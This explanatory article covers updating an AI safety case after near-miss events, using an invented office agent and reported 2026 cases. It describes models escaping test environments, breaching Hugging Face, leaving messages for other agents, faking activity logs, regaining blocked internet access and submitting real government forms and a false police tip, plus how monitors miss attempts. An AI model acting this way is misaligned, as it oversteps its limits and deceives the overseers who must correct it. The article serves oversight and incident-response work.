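# Updating a deployed AI system's safety argument after near-miss events

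## What a safety case claims and what a near-miss is

A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular purpose and setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries prepare safety cases to inform major decisions, such as whether to build a system or put it into service. Since 2024, governments and AI companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

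The people who write a safety case can use only what they know at the time. Once the system is in use, events occur that they did not foresee, and some of these nearly cause harm. The operator then has to work out how such an event affects the argument, and whether the system should keep running in the meantime. This is hard unless the argument is explicit enough for someone to identify the part that failed.

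### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. It includes a sketch of a case for a frontier model available to anyone with a free account.

A claim is any statement in a safety case that can be true or false. The top claim comes from the objective, and the rest of the case has to support it. In the GovAI sketch, the top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk. The sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The top claim has to be about an outcome. "We followed the industry standard" and "we tested the system with the best available methods" do not qualify, because a system could meet both descriptions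 and still be dangerous.

The argument breaks the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it. The GovAI sketch uses an "inability argument", which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it has none of a list of dangerous capabilities. The lowest sub-claims rest on evidence, such as test results or a report from a red team (a group whose job is to try to make the system fail).

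A safety case's scope covers its assumptions and the operating context (who can use the system, and with which safeguards). The GovAI sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and for a certain amount of further training. If changes exceed those allowances, the case lapses and the developer has to prepare a new one.

Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces the reader otherwise. So if a near-miss invalidates one of the argument's supports, the top claim becomes unproven again, and the operator cannot treat the system as safe just because no one has proved it dangerous.

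Writers often draw the argument as a diagram, and two notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation shows claims as "goals", reasoning steps as "strategies" and references to evidence as "solutions", with context and assumptions attached at the side. The Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation sorts much the same material into those three categories.

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, now publishes the standard for it. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), an assumption is a statement that the writers deliberately leave unsupported, and it applies to all of the argument below the point where they attach it. The standard gives the example of an argument that a system is safe because its builders have eliminated every hazard. This argument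 depends on the assumption that they have identified all credible hazards, so a single overlooked hazard would invalidate it. SCSC also warns that putting an argument into the notation does not make it true. The notation lets a critic object to a particular box or arrow.

In practice, people leave out parts of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published case about cyberattacks, written in Claims, Arguments, Evidence form, for putting evidence directly under a claim with no argument joining the two. This omission would matter if something later contradicted the claim. Either the evidence was wrong, or it was right but never supported the claim, and these need different repairs. A reader cannot tell which it was if the writers never wrote down the step between the evidence and the claim. Assurance engineers use the term "defeater" for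 a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them.

### How the practice reached frontier AI

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally provided assurance by showing that a product obeyed specific design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without thinking comprehensively about how its own system might fail. A safety case requires the developer to do that thinking, define what "safe enough" means for the system, and argue that the system meets that definition. The practice later spread to defence, aerospace and driverless cars.

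Safety cases are popular, but it is uncertain how well they work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way, partly because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare. Some critics think safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review.

People working on frontier AI took up the idea in 2024. That year, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) started a research programme on safety cases, and GovAI published its paper in October. AISI planned to write "sketches", partial cases that spell out how one safety method might work and what evidence would support it. It worked on these with GovAI, two AI companies, and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research, among others. Anthropic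 and Google DeepMind had already put versions of the idea into their safety policies.

AISI said that models at the time lacked the abilities needed for the most severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests showing that a model could not do certain things were enough. It thought that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more capable models. OpenAI took a similar position two years later. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It treats full safety cases as something to build towards, because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face.

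Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older assurance tradition, have a different complaint, which is that AI researchers borrowed the name "safety case" and left out much of the method. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the design and stays in use until the system retires, whereas the AI versions mostly argue, at release, that tests have found nothing wrong. They give the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. A test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument. The criticism seems right about much of the early work, and it matters for near-misses. If a developer writes the case to get through a release decision and then files it, nobody has the job of changing it when something goes wrong.

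Some AI researchers intend safety cases to be used after release. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes an incident response team that learns of a newly posted way around a model's safeguards. The team checks whether the safety case written at release already covers this possibility, and uses it to decide whether the existing safeguards are sufficient. Other researchers have proposed a dynamic safety case, which stays linked to live data so that changes in the system or its record trigger a review.

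### What counts as an incident and what counts as a near-miss

The most detailed official definitions for AI agents date from October 2026. The preceding summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. These incidents make it hard to argue that an agent with network access is safe because it is unable to cause harm. The safety argument has to rest mostly on safeguards, which can come close to failing.

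Three US agencies wrote the voluntary guidance: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They aimed it mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say it may also apply to those that deploy such agents. They write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", following current US government usage.

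NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set. Those measures may define the scope of the task or keep humans able to oversee it. The incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

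"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If someone hides text in a web page that tells an agent to leak files, and the agent obeys (prompt injection), the agencies regard the action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. This makes sense for guidance about agents that go wrong by themselves, and NIST has separate work on attacks against AI systems. An operator with a safety case should probably include these attacks when looking for near-misses. If a monitor nearly fails to stop a hijacked agent, that is still evidence about the monitor, and the safety case may well depend on the monitor regardless of who instructed the agent.

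Older safety fields usually define a near-miss by the harm avoided. On a building site, a near-miss is an event that hurt nobody and damaged nothing but easily could have. The October definition can classify the same event differently. If an agent breaks out of its permitted area, looks around the company's internal network and touches nothing, the event is a near-miss under the harm-based definition but an incident under the October one, because the agent has compromised a control.

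Official definitions also vary. In its press release about the guidance, NSA describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", a condition that is not in the guidance itself. Slides from an earlier NIST presentation propose a category of "AI-induced incidents", defined by the resulting harm. The long-standing US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies quote in a footnote, is broader in that it includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system and imminent threats to break a security policy. A company's security team could therefore log an event as an incident while its AI team logs the same event as a near-miss.

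The October approach is more useful for revising a safety case because breached controls and narrow escapes happen far more often than serious harms, and they usually bear on one identifiable claim. An incident here is an event in which harm occurred or the system significantly breached a limit set by the operator, whether or not it affected outsiders. A near-miss is an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

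### An invented example: the office agent

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A company runs an AI agent that does office work such as filing documents and answering routine requests. The agent completes 2,000 tasks a day, or 730,000 a year. A second system, the monitor, watches it and blocks actions outside the agent's assigned task. The company's top claim is that the agent will cause at most 0.1 serious harms a year, or one every ten years. Three sub-claims support it.

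| Claim | Upper limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How often the agent attempts an out-of-scope action | 1 task in 10,000 | 30,000 test tasks, no attempt |
| 2. How often the monitor misses an attempt | 1 attempt in 100 | 300 staged attempts, all stopped |
| 3. How often a missed attempt does serious harm | 1 missed attempt in 10 | Expert judgement, resting on the agent's limited permissions |

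The limits in claims 1 and 2 come from the rule of three, a statistical rule for estimating how large the rate of an event could still be when none occur in a test. Zero events in a test shows that the rate is probably not large, but it could still be above zero.

Suppose the true chance of an event is p in each trial, and that the trials do not influence each other. The chance of getting through n trials with no event is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%, so the value wanted is the p for which

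(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher than 3/n, a run of n trials without an event would turn up less than 5% of the time. This is what a "95% upper bound" means. For claim 1, n is 30,000 and the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. For claim 2, n is 300 and the bound is 3/300, or 1 in 100. (The exact figure for 300 trials is 0.994%, so the approximation costs very little.)

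The rule also requires the trials to resemble real use. The 30,000 test tasks amount to only 15 days of normal work, and they support claim 1 only if live tasks tempt the agent no more often than the test tasks did. Testers devised the 300 staged attempts, and the agent may think of others. Calculations from the test results cannot show whether either set of trials resembles real use.

Multiplying the claims gives the estimate of risk:

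- 730,000 tasks × 1/10,000 = 73 attempts a year
- 73 attempts × 1/100 = 0.73 missed attempts a year
- 0.73 missed attempts × 1/10 = 0.073 serious harms a year

That is about one serious harm in 14 years, and the limit is one in ten years, so the case passes narrowly. If the agent had made just one attempt in the 30,000 test tasks, the 95% bound for claim 1 would have risen to about 4.7 in 30,000 and the final figure to about 0.115 serious harms a year, which is over the limit. The estimate is cautious in that it takes claims 1 and 2 both at the top of their plausible ranges. But claim 3 has not been tested, so it has no confidence level.

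Multiplying the three rates assumes that they are independent. This can be false in at least two ways.

First, the agent might misbehave mostly in the situations where the monitor is weakest. Suppose half the tasks involve software the monitor reads poorly. On those tasks, the agent makes an attempt in 2 of every 10,000, and the monitor misses 2% of attempts. On the other half, the agent makes no attempts, and the monitor would catch any it did make. A test spread evenly over both halves would find an average attempt rate of 1 in 10,000 and an average miss rate of 1%, as claimed. But all 73 real attempts a year would come from the half the monitor reads poorly, so it would miss 1.46 of them, and the harm estimate would double to 0.146.

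Second, the attempts that get past the monitor might be more harmful than the ones it catches. The experts behind claim 3 reasoned from the agent's permissions, which are the same whether or not the monitor is working. If the actions that look most like ordinary work also reach the most sensitive files, the harm rate among missed attempts could be far above 1 in 10. At 1 in 2, the total would be 0.365 a year.

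Waiting for actual harm would be a poor way to discover any of this, so the operator has to learn from smaller events. If serious harms occur at random, an agent that averages one a year, ten times the limit, would still have about a 37% chance of causing none in its first year.

The company judges the safety case good enough and deploys the agent. In the first 25 days, the agent handles 50,000 live tasks. This is the exposure, the amount of use in which events could have occurred. The agent makes 12 out-of-scope attempts during these tasks. The monitor stops 11 and misses one, which does no harm only because a password the agent needed has expired.

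Under the October definitions, the twelfth attempt is a near-miss, though it is arguably an incident. Neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to make the attempt. The agent compromised no control in the sense that it gained no access, but a strict reader could count slipping past the monitor as a significant breach. The attempt caused no harm because the old password the agent tried had expired, but the safety case doesn't mention password expiry. The safeguards it relies on, called its credited safeguards, are the monitor and the agent's limited permissions.

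## Recognising a near-miss and deciding whether to pause

The monitor missed the office agent's twelfth attempt, so it raised no alert, and no customer had reason to complain. The only trace may be a rejected login in another system's log, among those that employees cause by mistyping. Someone has to notice that entry and connect it to the agent before the company can reconsider its safety case.

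The company then has to save the evidence, work out how much the agent had been used before the event, grade the event by what could have happened, and decide whether the agent keeps running. These steps overlap in practice, but saving the evidence comes first because logging systems delete old entries on a schedule. A cautious company may stop the agent for a few hours while it does the rest.

### Noticing events that hurt nobody

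Organisations often start investigating only when someone gets hurt or something breaks. The company would learn little about its office agent that way. If all three claims are exactly at their limits, investigating only serious harms would lead to one investigation about every 14 years. Investigating every missed attempt would lead to one about every 16 months, and reviewing every attempt would mean about six reviews a month.

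The company needs some way other than the monitor to find what the monitor missed. For example, people could read a random sample of finished tasks, or a slower and more expensive monitor could go back over old logs. Employees who see the agent do something odd also need somewhere to report it and someone obliged to read the report.

OpenAI had a warning of this kind before its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The break-in was an actual incident rather than a near-miss, and it happened during research, not in a deployed product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were taking internal cybersecurity tests in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and mostly apart from one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on a shared software server, and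 on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team observed both kinds of behaviour in late May.

The formal response began only after heavy agent activity knocked the server out on 4 July. The next day, the security team opened an incident, blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. The tests then resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know that agents had been using the server as a message board, or what that meant. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt the board. On 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. On 19 July an alert from OpenAI's security monitoring exposed all this.

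The outage drew a response because it counted as a harm, but the response dealt only with the outage. The observations in late May caused no damage and led to no action. OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals. It also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That test favours the monitoring, since OpenAI knew by then what to look for.

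### From occurrence to detection to notice

Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 let us separate the time an operator takes to find an event from the time it takes to tell anyone about it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including working around restrictions on paid data and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

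*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them.

In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a tip claiming that it might have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions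 did not rule out form submissions". The tip went to the police's spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*).

The dates below come from Hoefer; Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026); and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

| Event | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told the agency |
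|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |

Most of the delay came before detection. Anthropic told the agencies within about two weeks of finding out, but the tip had gone unnoticed for about ten weeks and the first visa application for about four months. If Anthropic had found that single application in May, it might have prevented the 19 in August.

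Both events were near-misses under the harm-based definition. Under the October definitions from NIST, NSA and CISA, the visa applications look more like an incident, as Hoefer argues, because the model left the practice environment and entered a live government process. The police tip is harder to classify because the model broke no explicit rule about forms.

### Saving the evidence and counting the exposure

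According to Hoefer, the same guidance asks an operator to respond to an event by preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, analysing the root cause, writing a report, and strengthening its controls before resuming. The guidance also recommends tamper-resistant logs, because the agent under investigation may be able to edit its logs. An independent investigation by the AI evaluation group METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

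For the office agent, the company needs the transcript of the twelfth task along with the exact version of the model, its instructions, the tools and permissions it had that day, and the version and settings of the monitor. It also needs a record of the state of the systems the agent touched, including the date the password expired. If the model's supplier ships an update the following week and the company reruns the task, it will be testing a different agent. Even with the same agent, one rerun proves little, because these models can behave differently given the same input.

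Repairs can destroy evidence too. The OpenAI security team's rebuild of the affected server in July also wiped the agents' message board. OpenAI could still date the first entry to 12 May, but an operator with poorer records might have lost the only sign that the agents were working together.

The next step is to count the exposure, meaning the use in which this kind of event could have happened. One missed attempt means something different after 50,000 tasks than after 500. The relevant use can be hard to identify in full. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company looked for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, scanned about 141,000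 of them, and found three incidents. The search missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then ran a broader scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four came from tests that were built by one outside partner and were misconfigured in the same way, so the incident rate should be based on the number of runs in those tests. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from settings where Claude probably couldn't reach an outside system, and including them would make the rate look tiny without showing that the risk was low.

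The office agent has a separate exposure for each claim. So far these are 50,000 tasks for the claim about how often it makes attempts, 12 known attempts for the claim about the monitor, and one missed attempt for the claim about harm. The monitor itself counted the 11 attempts it stopped, so the logs may contain other attempts that it missed. The company should search all 25 days of logs for them before it treats 12 as the total.

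### Grading by what could have happened

The twelfth attempt failed because the password had expired, and the next password might work. If the company graded the attempt by its result, it would ignore that risk and give the attempt the lowest possible grade.

A company that grades events by what could have happened needs a rule for which barriers to disregard. If it disregards all of them, every event becomes a catastrophe and the grades are useless. A reasonable rule is to disregard the safeguards that the safety case does not credit and keep the credited ones, unless the event casts doubt on them. For the twelfth attempt, the company would assume that the password had worked. The monitor had already failed, so the only safeguard left is the agent's limited permissions. The company should check those before relying on them, because an agent with narrow permissions arguably should not have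 been able to find a password. The grade then depends on what the account could open and whether the company could have undone the damage.

Anthropic describes its October cases as having had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. The comparison seems fair, but the phrase describes the outcome, which in Philadelphia depended on the police's spam filter. Without the filter, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist, or contacted the person whose details were on the form, if there were any. That would still be far from a disaster, so the severity grade would rise only a little. For the visa applications, the corresponding question is what would have happened if the model had completed them.

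### Who has to be told

The grade also affects whether the operator has to report the event. Companies have had wide discretion over what to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* compares how OpenAI treated two events. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face event as a conventional security incident because a third party had suffered a breach. It regarded the other, which involved a wiki, as closer to a research finding and did not disclose it until Reuters reported on it. Most near-misses will also look like research findings to the people who discover them.

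OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 with reports on six cases, sets out criteria for reporting "unexpected or concerning model behavior", which is broad enough to include near-misses. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI publishes a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving other organisations, take longer, and Fried and Sabin give no deadline for them. OpenAI may issue an early notice, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants a case disclosed but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

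The framework favours disclosure even when nobody is sure the event matters, which suits near-misses. Its main weakness is that it depends on someone flagging the case. The earliest of the six cases dated from the previous October, according to Fried and Sabin. OpenAI says it wants more objective criteria and hopes to develop them with other companies and regulators.

The laws are narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights,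 death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York's RAISE Act requires safety protocols, testing, audits and incident reports from the developers of frontier models. It also sets up an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). The governor's office has said that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. In the EU, companies that signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for other serious harm, according to The Next Web.

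| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| OpenAI's own framework | Concerning behaviour that an employee flags | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |

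The legal deadlines start when the developer learns of the event, so the ten weeks in which nobody at Anthropic knew about the police tip would not have counted towards any of them. A developer that looks less carefully for such events therefore has fewer deadlines to meet.

The Hugging Face breach fell outside California's SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody had died or been injured, and the breach happened during an evaluation. The office later added that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The breach might arguably fit the law's deception category, since the evaluation tested hacking skill and the agents also faked logs, but the state did not read it that way. A near-miss would almost certainly not meet the threshold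 either, since a completed break-in at another company did not.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, uses the same breach to argue for wider rules. The public learned of the recent events from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and the AI firms' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near-misses, as well as events during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and rules about which data developers must keep.

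The Hugging Face investigation supports the point about independence. METR and Redwood Research could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, which anyone revising a safety case would want to know.

The strongest worry about wider reporting is that reports could be used in court against the companies that write them. A useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company that expects to see its report in court has a reason to write vaguely or to avoid investigating. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some companies an incentive not to report. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbors",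 which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. This protection seems easier to defend for near-misses than for incidents, because a near-miss has no victim who would lose a claim.

The US federal government has moved in the other direction, at least in tone. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that disclosing incidents immediately was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this. The task force also warned that it would not tolerate late notification. This may speed up reports of events that companies have already found, but it does not help companies to be candid. The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA at least creates a channel for reporting near-misses to the government.

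None of this would help much with the office agent, because California's and New York's laws and the EU code apply to the developers of the most capable models, and the company only uses one. The company's most useful report would probably go to the model's supplier, which could check whether other customers' agents have made similar attempts.

### Stopping, restricting or carrying on

Reporting can wait a few days, but the agent handles another 2,000 tasks every day. The company can stop it completely, narrow its permissions, supervise it more closely, or leave it running as it is.

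A full stop makes the most sense when a safeguard that the safety argument relies on has failed and nobody knows why. Whatever caused the monitor to fail could do so again on the next task, and the company has no basis for estimating how soon. Stopping also keeps the evidence from changing. But the company loses the system's work. Employees who take over the filing will make their own mistakes, and some may turn to other AI tools that nobody monitors. The operator also stops collecting live data about the system.

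The drawbacks of pausing came up in June 2026, when a US export-control order effectively made Anthropic deactivate Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Anthropic responded that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around its safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if most models have some weakness of this sort, a rule that stops a system after any bypass, however minor, would leave few systems running.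 The decision to pause therefore has to depend on the near-miss's grade.

Narrowing permissions is less disruptive than pausing the system, provided that the operator knows which permission the harm would go through. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the police tip and the visa applications. It intends to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Without web access, a model cannot submit a form to a real police department. However, an agent may find another route when the operator blocks one, as happened at OpenAI in July, when the security team closed a known weakness and the agents were back on the internet within days.

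Closer supervision lets the system keep running and produces new evidence, but it can be expensive. If a person spent one minute checking each of the office agent's 2,000 daily tasks, the checks would take more than 33 hours a day and require at least four full-time reviewers. Nearly every task would be harmless, so the reviewers would probably start approving without reading. The company could have people approve only the actions that involve passwords or unfamiliar files, but it would be assuming that it can recognise dangerous actions in advance.

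Leaving the system as it is can also be right. The event may have a low grade, or a credited safeguard may have stopped it as the safety case predicted. Some systems prevent more harm than they cause. If the agent were screening emergency calls, switching it off for a week might be more dangerous than another missed attempt. A company that carries on should write down its reasons at the time, because busy staff will otherwise accept "nothing bad happened" as a sufficient reason.

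The choice also depends on how long the investigation will take. Suppose the office agent is ten times as dangerous as its limit allows and causes one serious harm a year on average. Running it for another week adds about a 2% chance of a serious harm, and running it for six months adds about 39%. If it were a hundred times as dangerous as the limit, even one week would add about 17%. So it can be reasonable to keep the agent running for a few days if the plausible risk is not too far over the limit. Running it for months at the same risk can be unreasonable, and short delays tend to become long ones.

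### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI used several of these measures at once after the Hugging Face breach. The company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some workloads restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research.

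OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened and attacked its own research environments and extended its monitoring. In mid-August, its largest planned training run and many workloads involving Astra, an unreleased model, were still on hold.

The breach was only part of the reason for OpenAI's pause. On 7 August, the company had determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. The threshold might have triggered a pause anyway, so this pause is hard to use as evidence of how a company responds to an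 unexpected event. Anthropic's response had a clearer cause. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the three incidents it disclosed in July, and also briefly paused its in-house tests.

OpenAI's rule for handling alerts is the part of its response that would transfer best to a deployed system. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They therefore need evidence to justify continuing, which matches a safety case's assumption that a system is unsafe until someone has shown otherwise. Without such a rule, the people on call would have to find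 enough evidence to justify a stop, usually at a bad hour and when colleagues want the run to finish.

How well the rule works depends on how often the monitor is wrong. If most alerts are false and hard to check, the teams will pause constantly and then feel pressure to declare alerts false too easily. Thirty minutes may also be too long. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, so an agent could have close to an hour before anyone stops it. The company wants to move to fully automatic shutdown for the most severe cases. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the wider security work.

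On 20 September, another OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the automatic shutdown failed (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

### The decision to keep the 737 MAX flying

In aviation's best-known decision not to pause, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying while engineers prepared a fix. The decision followed an accident, not a near-miss, but the choice between stopping and continuing was the same.

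Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. The same fault had caused a near-miss on the aircraft's previous flight, the day before, when the crew regained control by switching off the electric trim that MCAS was using. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew's written report left out some of the most important details, including that they had switched off the trim. The airline put the aircraft back into service the next morning.

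On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle the fault, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software. In December the agency calculated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (September 2020). That is roughly one every two or three years for several decades.

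The FAA considered this risk unacceptable in the long run, but judged that the directive would control it for the months until the new software was ready. On 10 March 2019, before the software was ready, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another MCAS failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

A second crash within five months does not by itself prove the estimate wrong, since rare events sometimes happen early. The weaker part of the decision was the temporary safeguard. The FAA relied on pilots to recognise the fault among several simultaneous warnings and follow the procedure in time, with little evidence that ordinary crews would do so. An operator who relies on a temporary measure to keep a system running is treating it as a safeguard, and needs the same evidence that it works as for any other safeguard.

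This counts against just telling the staff who oversee the office agent to watch it more carefully. The company does not know why the monitor missed the twelfth attempt, the agent's safety case had passed only narrowly, and people can do the agent's work for a few weeks at a tolerable cost. The company therefore pauses the agent after 50,000 recorded tasks and will set the conditions for restarting it once it knows what went wrong.

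## Finding which claims the event contradicts

With the office agent switched off, the company has time to work out what the twelfth attempt means for its safety case. Whoever revises the case needs to know which claims are in doubt and why.

### Tracing the event through the argument

The tracing has five steps:

1. Write down what happened, in order.
2. List every safeguard that acted, failed or never got the chance to act.
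3. Match each safeguard to a claim in the safety case, and note any that has no claim.
4. Follow the doubt upward, to the claims that depend on the doubtful one.
5. Follow it sideways, to claims that share its evidence or assumptions.

Suppose the agent found the password in an old document it had permission to read, and tried it on an employee's account. The first three steps then produce this table.

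| Point in the sequence | What happened | Matching claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses an action | It tried to log in to an account outside its task | 1 (how often it attempts this) |
| The monitor checks the action | It let the login through | 2 (how often the monitor misses) |
| The account checks the password | The password had expired, so the login failed | None |
| The agent's permissions limit the damage | They never came into play | 3 (how often a miss does serious harm) |

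The last row is easy to leave out, because a safeguard that never acted leaves nothing in the logs.

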